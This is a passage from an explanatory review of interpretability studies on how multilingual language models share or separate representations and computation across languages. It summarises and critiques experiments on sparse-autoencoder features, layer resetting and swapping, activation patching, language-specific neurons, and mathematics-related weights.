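Some studies count shared features and others count language-specific ones. A layer can have many of both, so finding language-specific features at a layer is not evidence that languages share little there. Suppose an early layer has 1,000 active shared features and 200 language-specific ones, and a middle layer has 3,000 of each. The middle layer has three times as many shared features, but they make up 50 per cent of its total, compared with 83 per cent in the early layer. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked features by how much more active they were in one language than in others, and found strongly language-specific ones at every layer. Removing them mainly reduced the model's ability in one language.

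The number of shared features found at each layer also depends on which part of the layer the autoencoder reconstructs. The Llama 3.2 study used only the feed-forward output, while the Qwen study used the whole residual stream, including what earlier layers added. If layer 4 adds a shared feature that persists until layer 12, the first method counts it only at layer 4, while the second can count it at every layer from 4 to 12. Early layers could therefore create many of the shared features that researchers find in middle layers.

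An autoencoder's features depend on its training text. The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 were trained mainly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, but the study used them on 15 languages, including Thai and Korean. An autoencoder trained on little Thai is likely to learn few features specific to it and to reconstruct Thai text largely from features learned in other languages, which can make those features look more general than they are. It may also divide English into many finer features, each too rare to pass a frequency filter. Harrasse and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their own multilingual autoencoders.

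*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features in Llama 3 8B and Aya that respond to grammatical number, gender and tense in many languages. Removing only the multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance across languages.

In mathematical text, shared formatting is especially easy to mistake for shared reasoning. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), many of the most consistently shared features responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, and others responded to the start of a step as early as layer 3. An English and a French solution can therefore share many features at a low layer, before the model has worked out the answer.

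## What happens when particular layers are changed?

Similarity scores and feature counts show what languages have in common at a layer, but later layers may not use it. To find out what a layer contributes, researchers change it and observe the effect on the output. If resetting a layer ruins a model's Russian but not its English, that layer was important for Russian, regardless of how similar the two languages' vectors were.

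A damaged layer passes unfamiliar vectors to every layer above it, so a score may drop because of this general disturbance rather than the loss of what the layer itself does. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as testing the same change in English or copying in a vector from an unrelated sentence. What the result means also depends on whether they changed the layer's weights, which apply to every text, or its state for one text.

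### Resetting layers in multilingual BERT

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) reported an early experiment of this kind in *First Align, then Predict*. They studied multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. Researchers often trained it further on a task in one language, then used it for the same task in others, which worked surprisingly well. Muller and colleagues wanted to know which layers made this possible.

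Researchers replaced the weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, trained the whole model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others from a set of 17. One task was parsing, in which the model identifies which word each word depends on and how the two are related. The table shows the results after training in English.

| Layers reset | English score | Average score in other languages |
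|---|---|---|
| None | 88.98 | 53.23 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Resetting the bottom two layers hardly affected the English score but lowered the other languages' scores by nearly 30 per cent. Resetting the top two barely lowered the English score and raised the other languages' scores by a point. The pattern was similar for labelling parts of speech and recognising names, and when the training language was Russian or Arabic.

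To check whether scores fall more in other languages only because those languages differ from the training material, Muller and colleagues tested the parser on other kinds of English. Resetting the bottom two layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on literature and 2.14 on web text. It lowered the score by 5.82 points on French translations of the original English test sentences, which kept the same subject matter.

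English probably recovered because the randomised layers could relearn it from the many English sentences in the further training, which included none in Hindi or Czech. The original weights of the bottom layers must therefore have contained something specific to those languages, or to their connection with English, that English examples could not restore.

The researchers also used CKA to measure the similarity of translations. Between English and Russian, it rose to about 78 per cent at layer 5 and then fell. Resetting the lower layers reduced this similarity. They concluded that the lower part of the network brings languages together and the upper part performs the task independently of the language.

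This resembles Chen and colleagues' conclusion about LLaMA 2, but in multilingual BERT, layers 1 and 2 mattered most for transfer, while the languages were most alike at layer 5. The weights in those early layers seem to matter because they help produce a shared representation a few layers later. Resetting the top layers did no harm in multilingual BERT, but that result does not carry over to LLaMA 2. Multilingual BERT only had to output labels in these tasks, whereas a model that writes French has to turn its internal state back into French words.

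### Exchanging layers between models

Math word problems with worked solutions are plentiful in English but scarce in languages such as Swahili. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this shortage by building one model from two. They trained some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems and others on general, non-mathematical instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

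The researchers then compared the weights of each copy with the original. In the mathematics models, the first 16 of the 32 layers had hardly changed, and most of the change was in the second half. In the language models, the largest changes were in the attention weights of the first and last few layers. When they set the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models back to their original weights, the models kept their gains in mathematics, so those seven layers could take weights from the language model instead.

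The procedure, called *layer swapping*, goes through the layers one by one. With layers numbered from 0 to *L* − 1, *b* layers taken at the bottom and *u* at the top, the rule is:

- layers 0 to *b* − 1: use the language model's weights
- layers *b* to *L* − 1 − *u*: use the mathematics model's weights
- layers *L* − *u* to *L* − 1: use the language model's weights

With *L* = 32, *b* = 5 and *u* = 2, the language model supplies layers 0–4 and 30–31, and the mathematics model supplies layers 5–29. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' weights in a few layers at each join, but found no significant benefit. Averaging did work best for the table of token vectors and the final output step.

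The combined models solved the following percentages of MGSM problems, averaged over nine pairings of three mathematics models with three language models. The figures for the separate models are averages over three models.

| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | All weights averaged | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
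| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu. In Bengali it beat the mathematics model only after the researchers chose the best arrangement of layers, and in Japanese it did worse even then. The researchers suspect their Japanese models were weak, because training had barely improved them on other tests. The gains are also small. The 2.9-point gain in Swahili amounts to about seven of MGSM's 250 problems, and training a single model on both datasets gave 32.1 per cent, almost the same as swapping.

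Still, the swap works even though the mathematics training used only English. That training mainly changed layers in the second half of the network, and those changes helped with problems in Swahili. The states that reach the middle layers must therefore be similar enough in the two languages for the same weights to work on both. This suggests that the model's representations of the two languages converge by about half depth, below most of the layers that learned mathematics.

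However, the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to where a model does mathematics. Llama 3.1 already solved 56 per cent of the English problems before this training, so the layers it used to solve them may have needed little change.

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested this more directly by freezing some layers during mathematics training so that they could not change. Four models solved an average of 79.8 per cent of the English problems with the bottom eight and top four layers frozen, close to the 80.1 per cent they solved with nothing frozen. They solved 78.2 per cent with the middle layers frozen instead, slightly less than the 78.4 per cent they solved before training. The middle layers therefore seem to matter most for learning mathematics, though the 1.6-point difference between freezing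 the outer layers and freezing the middle ones is only about four problems per model.

Layer swapping again gave modest gains. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the four models solved an average of 19.0 per cent of problems before training, 20.4 per cent after training on both datasets together and 21.5 per cent after swapping. Bandarkar and Peng think the exchanged layers fit together because brief training changes the weights in a nearly linear way, so changes from two models can be combined. Both models also start from the same weights. Models trained from scratch on different languages, like those Zhou and colleagues compared, use different coordinates, so they could not exchange layers as simply.

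### Middle layers from a model that reasons in English

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained six versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. They trained each version on about ten billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. For each language except English, they also trained a version that read and answered questions in that language but reasoned in English. These versions scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

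The researchers then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French version, counting from 0, with those of the English version. The combined model still reasoned in French, and its average rose from 72.4 to 74.7, closing 89 per cent of the gap to the version that reasoned in English. On a corrected edition of MGSM, its score rose from 92.8 to 97.4. The swap more than closed the gap in Spanish, and closed 83 per cent of it in German, 60 per cent in Swahili and only 27 per cent in Chinese.

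The researchers moved this ten-layer window up and down the French model. Accuracy improved noticeably only when the window included the middle layers, and the model stopped reasoning in French when the window extended above layer 22. For Chinese, the limit was slightly lower. Exchanging layers 13 to 22 made about 60 per cent of the reasoning texts switch to English partway through, so the researchers exchanged only layers 13 to 20.

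Lasbordes and colleagues also compared how training changed the weights in the six versions. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the changes in every pair of versions. It was low at both ends of the network and about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22, so training in different languages pushed the middle layers in similar directions. The changes were of similar size at every depth, unlike those from the much shorter mathematics training in Llama 3.1. The lowest layers of the English version therefore changed about as much as the middle ones, but transferring them brought little benefit.

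Middle layers from the German or Chinese version did not improve the French one. The researchers concluded that the English version has the strongest reasoning layers, perhaps because the original model's middle layers already favoured English. The German and Chinese versions were not much better than the French one, so their layers had little to add even if they were compatible, and the result therefore does not count against a shared representation.

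Swapping layers can transfer safe behaviour between models, as well as mathematical ability. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combined models tuned in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu with one trained on English examples of safe answers. They chose layers automatically, according to how much each kind of training had changed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 53.9 to 31.4 per cent, though a fixed choice of layers did about as well. In Qwen3 8B, the swap did not make the Swahili answers safer.

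### Averaging a concept across languages

Activation patching changes a model's internal state for a single text but not its weights. In the experiment with the words for "book" and "lemon", Dumas and colleagues found that the output language enters the final token's vector before the concept does. This finding does not show whether Llama 2 represents a book in the same way whatever the input language, or holds a German version of the concept and converts it directly to Italian.

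To decide between these possibilities, the researchers averaged states across languages. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, the average should keep the concept and blur only the language, as in Schut and colleagues' experiment with Canada's capital. If the concept and language are inseparable, the average would mix different representations, and the model should translate it badly.

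Dumas and colleagues averaged a model's states for one concept across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They inserted the average at the last token of a different word in a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. Llama 2 7B then produced the Chinese word for the inserted concept, with a higher probability than when the state came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. The researchers found the same benefit in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23. The models could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged state.

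This is good evidence that the models can use a common representation of a word, but it does not show how early that representation forms. The researchers replaced the state at a chosen layer and at every layer above it, so a patch starting at layer 0 also supplied the averaged states of the middle layers. The patch worked when it started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. After that, the final token's state already contained the original concept. The common representation must exist by about layer 16 of 32, but it could have formed at any earlier point.

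The concepts were also simple, and most were easy to picture. In other tasks, the concept and the language may enter the final vector in a different order. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues in which the concept entered first.

### Separating content from a default towards English

Qian and Scherrer extended this kind of experiment to whole sentences. They looked for cases where a model succeeded in one language and failed in another with the same content. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, at one layer at a time. The comparison depends on which successful run supplies the vector:

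| Copied vector | What it can carry |
|---|---|
| Matched: from the same sentence | The sentence's content and general signals, such as the output language |
| Shuffled: from another sentence | The wrong content and the same general signals |
| Mean: the average of all successful runs | Mainly the general signals |

If only the matched vector helps, the patch must have supplied something specific to the sentence. In a fourth version, the researchers added the average difference between successful and failing runs to the existing state.

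The switch to English at layer 16 of 34 was about equally strong in all four versions. Content begins to matter at layer 17. In pairs with the same output language, where no switch was possible, the matched vector at that layer raised similarity to the reference translation by 1.79 points on a 100-point scale, while the shuffled vector lowered it by 2.35.

The change was much sharper in reading comprehension. The researchers selected questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, such as Swedish and Norwegian. With the matched vector, accuracy on the version it had got wrong rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean vectors, accuracy levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Because the sample contained only questions the model had got wrong, almost any disturbance would raise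 its accuracy towards chance, so the score of 0.22 at layer 16 is not evidence of partial understanding.

But the correct output in this test is a letter from A to D. The vector at layer 17 may have carried only the choice of "B", which means the same in Swedish and Norwegian even if the model represents the two passages differently. The averaged concepts in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues are therefore better evidence of shared meaning. The reading test is mainly useful for showing when the answer becomes available at the final token.

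When the successful run produced a language other than English, the output language mostly switched at layers 22 to 24, and the switch was often incomplete. At most, 44 per cent of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12 per cent from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. Early readout also supports a switch in the late layers. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24.

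Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments with two other models and found the same order at different depths:

| Model | Default towards English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 16 (0.47) | Layer 17 (0.50) | Layer 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Layer 18 (0.56) | Layer 19 (0.59) | Layer 28 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 (0.41) | Layer 14 (0.44) | Layer 24 (0.75) |

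The numbers in brackets are relative depths. In Llama, the switch to English built up over several layers, and content already made a small difference when the switch appeared, so the first two steps are harder to separate.

The late choice of language seems to conflict with the "lemon" experiment, where Italian was already present in the final vector at layer 12 of 32. The difference may depend on which languages were used. In Gemma, other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet switched at about the same depth as English, while languages in other scripts and pairs of closely related languages switched later. Italian belongs with the first group.

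These layer numbers describe only the last token. A model may have computed the meaning of a passage in much earlier layers, at the positions of its words, before attention moved the result to the end of the prompt. The layer at which a patch starts to work is therefore the latest layer at which the model could have computed the content.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English by adding or removing the sparse features most closely associated with the two languages. At the layer where the switch appears, copying or shifting the whole vector put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English. Changing the features put only 0 to 5 per cent into English, no more than without any change. This shows a limit of counting sparse features, since a signal can strongly affect the output even when the features selected for it do not reproduce that effect.

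### Retraining the upper layers

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, studied models that find the right answer but give it in the wrong language. They trained four models on factual questions in English and then asked similar questions in six other languages. To measure the models' choice of language, they used questions whose answers differ between the two languages and calculated:

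share in the question's language = correct answers in that language / (correct answers in that language + correct answers in English)

After training in English, Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.6 per cent of the French questions correctly, counting answers in either language, but only 12.3 per cent of those correct answers were in French. A version trained in French answered 66.0 per cent correctly, and 87.5 per cent of its correct answers were in French. The two versions therefore differed more in which language they used than in their ability to answer.

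The researchers next trained only the lower or upper layers of the English-trained model on the other language. The table gives the share of correct answers in the question's language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Trained in English | Then lower layers retrained | Then upper layers retrained | All layers trained in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 49 | 82 | 91 |
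| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 59 | 85 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 76 | 91 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 78 | 92 | 92 |

Rahmati and colleagues concluded that the upper layers largely determine the output language. Retraining these layers worked best, especially in the smallest model, where they make up only 6 of the 16 layers. But in the two largest models, retraining the lower layers also raised the share from below 15 to more than 75 per cent. The lower layers can evidently send a signal that causes the upper layers to produce French, even if the upper layers' weights do not change. This kind of experiment shows where training can correct the problem, and there may be several such places.

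This fits the explanation that the upper layers scored lower in Chen and colleagues' test with translated answers because of a bias toward English rather than weaker ability in French.

### Changing only language-specific neurons

If the neurons specific to Urdu limit a model's performance in Urdu, strengthening or training them should help. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They identified the language-specific neurons with Tang and colleagues' entropy method and a second method based on unusually high activations. They then trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu.

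The researchers set each language's neurons to their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language. With the entropy method, Llama's accuracy changed from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. Other fixed values did no better overall. On questions about a passage, the same change reduced exact answers in Chinese from 56 to 10 per cent.

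Training the neurons did not help either. Accuracy in Urdu stayed at about 70 per cent whether Mondal and colleagues trained the English neurons, the Urdu neurons or both, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. They suspect that the neurons respond to several unrelated things, so changing them for one language interferes with their other functions.

However, the training experiment is a weak test of the neurons' importance. The researchers also trained the attention steps, which may have learned the task without the neurons. All the examples were in English, so neurons that respond mainly to Urdu would rarely have been active, and training could have done little to improve them.

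Setting the neurons from the entropy method to zero barely changed Llama's judgements about pairs of sentences, with accuracy in Hindi falling only from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. In the question-answering test, however, exact answers in Hindi fell from 38 to 23 per cent. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that such neurons matter for producing text in a language. The neurons can be necessary for producing text even if changing them doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

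### Shared states from language-specific weights

Some of these results seem to conflict about the lowest layers. Resetting them in multilingual BERT harmed transfer between languages the most, which suggests that they hold what languages share. But training Llama 3.1 in a particular language changed its lowest layers the most, and the second layer of LLaMA 2 70B has many language-specific neurons. Both findings suggest that the lowest layers hold what is specific to each language.

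Tang and colleagues' account resolves the contradiction, because it holds that language-specific weights in the lowest layers help to produce a shared state in higher layers. If so, resetting those weights would stop the model from converting Hindi or Czech into the shared state, and training on Swahili would make it better at converting Swahili. Both results could occur even if the state at the lowest layers differed between languages.

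The experiments on the middle layers support the second half of this account. In Qwen3, weights trained on English reasoning can work on French, and Llama 2 can use a concept averaged over five languages. Both would be difficult if each language had its own representation throughout the network. The useful layers in Qwen3 lie at relative depths of about 0.36 to 0.64, and the concept in Llama 2 becomes available to the final token at about 0.5. In multilingual BERT, the similarity between languages peaked at 0.42.

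None of this rules out sharing in the lower layers, and shared word meanings there would fit the results for colour names and for the word "small". A stricter test would insert the averaged state for a word at one low layer and let the layers above it run normally. If Llama 2 still translated the concept correctly from a patch at layer 3 but not from one at layer 1, the shared form would have to be usable by layer 3. Dumas and colleagues replaced the later layers as well, so their experiment cannot show how early the shared form becomes usable.

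## Do languages share the computation that solves the problem?

A model can represent translations of a problem similarly even if it solves them with different computations. Suppose a middle layer holds similar vectors for the English and French versions of the chocolate problem. One group of neurons could still subtract 35 from 74 in English while another group does it in French. Both versions pass through the same weights, but the weights each version depends on most may differ.

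Researchers have therefore looked for more direct evidence than similar vectors. They have examined whether a skill learned in one language carries over to others, which parts of the network affect the answer in each language, and whether part of the model's internal state in one language works in another.

### Reasoning transfers better than facts

Some questions require facts that the model learned in training, and others require only inferences from what the prompt says. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, compared how well these two abilities transfer. They trained four models, including the chat version of LLaMA 2 7B, on questions in English and tested them in nine other languages. They measured the result with a transfer ratio:

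transfer ratio = (share of the questions answered correctly in English that are also correct in the other language − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions correctly in English and 185 of them correctly in French. The share is 185/200 = 0.925, so the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.9.

The researchers first used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The prompt included none, one, two or all of these facts. The ratio was higher in every language when the prompt included them all, and in LLaMA 2 it rose with the number of facts. Results on QASC, a set of science questions, were similar.

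They then wrote questions that need no stored facts. An arithmetic question asks for the sum of two numbers, such as 11 and 645. A symbolic question asks for the result of swapping two words in a list and deleting one. A logic question uses invented names. For example, the model is told that Alex is Aurora Vale and that everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, and it has to conclude that Alex is Omicron Delta. In seven of the nine languages, the transfer ratio was often above 90 per cent.

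LLaMA 2 did much worse in Arabic and Hebrew, but this seems to be because it understands those languages poorly. Versions of the models trained further in Hebrew reached a ratio above 95 per cent. Training on the reasoning questions in Arabic or Hebrew instead of English made little difference to the ratios.

High transfer is evidence that languages share computation, because training that changed only English-specific parts of the model should not have helped in Polish. To look for this shared computation directly, Hu and colleagues recorded which neurons were strongly active at a question's last token. They calculated the overlap by multiplying the number of languages by the number of neurons active in all of them, then dividing by the sum of the active neuron counts for each language. If 100 neurons are active in each of two languages and 60 are active in both, the overlap is 2 × 60 /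 200 = 0.6.

The overlap was higher for reasoning questions than for factual questions at every threshold the researchers tried. Training on reasoning raised it further, while training on factual questions did not. Hu and colleagues suggested that models store facts separately for each language but use similar neurons to reason in different languages.

The format of the questions may explain part of this difference. The reasoning questions came from templates and all ended with four lettered options, while the factual questions came from other datasets. Even unrelated reasoning questions might activate many of the same neurons. Comparing the overlap between translations of the same question with the overlap between unrelated questions from the same template would show how much depends on the problem itself.

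### Shared and separate attention heads

Some questions require both recall and reasoning. To name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to identify Australia and then recall Canberra. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the *attention heads* that connect these two steps. Each attention step has many heads working in parallel, and each head can move different information between tokens.

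The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. They looked for heads that mattered when the model had to work out the country but not when the question named it. One pool of heads ranked highly in all five languages. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages raised the loss on the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads.

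Strengthening the shared heads also corrected up to 51.7 per cent of the questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. In those cases, the model already had the facts and a mechanism for combining them, but the mechanism's effect was too weak.

Each language also had its own pool of heads, and these pools hardly overlapped, averaging 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen on a scale where 1 means identical pools. This is partly because Kim and colleagues removed the heads common to all five languages before searching for language-specific ones. But they also kept the person's name in its English spelling in every prompt, which probably made the five versions more alike. The experiment therefore supports a mixture of shared and separate computation, but it cannot show how large each part is.

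### Which weights matter for mathematics

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied the same question to individual weights and to word problems. They used GSM8K in English and machine translations of it into German, French and Hindi. Their models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each text, they scored every weight by its size and the size of the activation it receives:

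score of a weight = |weight| × size of its input over the whole text

A weight of −0.2 with an input of size 5 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5. The researchers added up the scores over many word problems in one language and selected a fixed proportion of the highest-scoring weights in each layer. They did the same with non-mathematical exam questions or reading-comprehension passages, then removed from the first selection every weight that also appeared in the second. They treated the remaining weights as specific to mathematics in that language.

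For each pair of languages, the overlap was highest in the intermediate layers, where it was well above chance, and close to chance in the first few and last few layers. Selecting the top 1 per cent of weights gives a chance overlap of about 0.005. German and French overlapped most, and Hindi overlapped less with English than with German or French.

The overlap between English and Hindi may be low because their sets differ in size, since English had the most mathematics-specific weights and Hindi the fewest. If the English set had 1,000 weights, the German set 600 and the Hindi set 400, Hindi's overlap would be only 0.4 with English and 0.67 with German, even if both larger sets contained every Hindi weight. Shomali and colleagues mention this explanation, but also suggest that languages other than English may share weights that English uses less.

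The method does not quite support their interpretation of the larger English set as a more distributed and resilient circuit for mathematics. Each selection starts with the same number of weights in every language, then removes those that also score highly on non-mathematical text. The larger set therefore means that the weights used for mathematical and other text overlap less in English.

The score also separates computation from activations less well than it seems to. A weight's score can differ between languages only because the incoming activations differ. We should therefore expect low overlap in the first layers, where English and Hindi tokens have different embedding vectors. The high overlap in the middle layers may partly reflect how similar the activations for translations are there.

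Removing the weights gives stronger evidence that they matter. The table shows accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B before and after the researchers zeroed the mathematics-specific weights among the top 0.1 per cent. The figures after removal are calculated from the relative changes they report.

| Language | Word problems, before | Word problems, after | Reading comprehension, before | Reading comprehension, after |
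|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.0 | 6.3 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| German | 23.5 | 7.8 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| French | 18.5 | 7.5 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| Hindi | 14.5 | 3.5 | 29.9 | 28.8 |

Mathematics scores fell sharply while reading comprehension scores barely changed. But guessing on the reading test would score 25 per cent, so the Hindi reading score had little room to fall. Removing random parts of each set lowered mathematics scores roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed, so the effect does not depend on a few critical weights. A more direct test of sharing would remove the weights selected in English and measure how much the Hindi score falls.

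Shomali and colleagues also strengthened the weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smallest model. This raised English accuracy by about three percentage points at best, and often lowered accuracy in Hindi. Where it helped, it mostly corrected calculations and left the solution steps unchanged. The selected weights therefore seem to have more to do with arithmetic than with following the story. In the two larger models, a multiplier of 1.01 made little difference.

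Removing about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its English accuracy from 73.5 to about 88 per cent. When the grader accepted answers in any format, accuracy rose only from 81.5 to about 85 per cent. Most of the first gain came from shorter solutions in the required format, so a change in a mathematics score does not always mean a change in mathematical ability.

### From digits to number words

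Comparing the same arithmetic problem in digits and in words is simpler, because there is no story to understand. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as 44 + 22, or "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós". The median model solved 87.4 per cent of the problems in digits, 36.4 per cent in English words, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian.

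To find the neurons responsible, the researchers paired each problem with a version in which the signs were reversed, such as 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other:

contribution = (activation on the original − activation on the reversed version) × effect of a small change in that activation on the preference

This approximates activation patching for all neurons at once. The top 1 per cent of neurons formed the *circuit* for that format. On average, the circuit for digits overlapped with the circuit for English words by 0.145, with the Spanish one by 0.078 and with the Italian one by 0.069. Since the circuits are the same size, the digit circuit shared about a quarter of its neurons with the English one, a seventh with the Spanish one and an eighth with the Italian one. Random circuits would overlap by only 0.005.

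The shared neurons were few, but they helped predict which problems a model would solve. When a model made little use of the digit circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it used the circuit more, it was more likely to succeed, though it still often failed. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by copying the actual activations of the digit circuit between the paired problems. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and word format they could test, the copied activations had more effect on problems the model had solved.

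When the researchers chose problems so that Llama 3.1 8B had 80 per cent accuracy in every format, each format's circuit, not just the digit circuit, predicted success in every other format. We would expect this if all four formats use a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

The experiment tested single calculations without written steps and examined only feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt. Neurons there may also help choose between writing "66" and "sesenta y seis", which would lower the overlap even if the addition used the same neurons. The experiment is still better evidence of shared computation than similar vectors are, because it links the use of particular neurons to correct answers.

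### Answers that appear before the reasoning does

In longer problems, a model can do part of the calculation internally and part by writing out steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested how much of the calculation models do internally in the 11 languages of MGSM. They used three Qwen2.5-based models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. After each model had written a full solution, they kept only the first 10 per cent of its sentences, then 20 per cent and so on, and each time asked for the answer immediately.

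A correct answer from a shortened solution might simply repeat a number the model had already written. The researchers therefore calculated a *latent reasoning score* that discounts such cases:

latent reasoning score = area under the curve of *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)), for *r* from 0 to 1

Here *r* is the fraction of the solution visible to the model, *a* is its accuracy at that point, and *g* is the share of correct cases in which the visible part already contains the answer. For example, if accuracy is 0.6 when the model sees half the solution, and that half already contains the answer in a quarter of the correct cases, the curve's value at that point is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

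| Model | English, area under accuracy curve | English, latent reasoning score | Swahili, area under accuracy curve | Swahili, latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 14 billion | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that latent reasoning is much weaker in languages with little training text, and that models depend more on written steps in Swahili. The scores support the first conclusion but not the second. In the largest model, the latent reasoning score is 79 per cent of the area under the accuracy curve in Swahili and 71 per cent in English. So when the model was right in Swahili, it was no more likely to have already written the answer than when it was right in English. The latent reasoning score is lower in Swahili mainly because the model was right less often.

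The score also depends on how a model writes out its solutions. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model but was trained differently, often writes the answer within the first fifth of its solution and then keeps checking it. It scored 0.11 in English and 0.18 in Swahili, though it was far more accurate in English.

On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, the three original models showed almost no latent reasoning, scoring 0.03 to 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. They could answer some school problems without writing anything, but they rarely had the answer to a competition problem before writing it down.

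Some of the early answers on MGSM may have come from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The largest model still gave the old answer to 32 per cent of the changed English problems and 37 per cent of the Swahili ones. About a tenth of the changes did not affect the correct answer, so these figures slightly overstate memorisation. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81 per cent in English and 83 per cent in Swahili, still without written reasoning.

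They also used early readout to track the correct answer's rank among all possible next tokens. Within each model, the rank improved similarly from layer to layer in every language, which they took as a sign that the internal mechanism is largely the same. But they tracked only the answer's first token, which in Qwen models is a single digit. All digits probably become more likely as the model prepares to write a number, so the curves could look alike even if the calculations differed. The curves also show only when the answer becomes readable, and two separate sets of neurons could produce it at the same depth.

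Similarity to English did not guarantee a correct answer either. In German, the model's internal states were almost as close to their English counterparts when it got a problem wrong as when it got one right. In Thai, they were closer when the model was right. In Swahili, they were less close whether it was right or wrong.

### Swapping features between languages

If two languages use a feature in the same way, replacing its strength in one language with its strength in the other should do little harm. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* tested this in five small models that solved MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. At each selected layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder that represents every state with 128 active features. They counted how many of these features were active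 in both languages of a pair.

| Model | Layers examined, counting from 0 | Active features shared (per cent) | Problems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15–30 | 87–96 | 137 |
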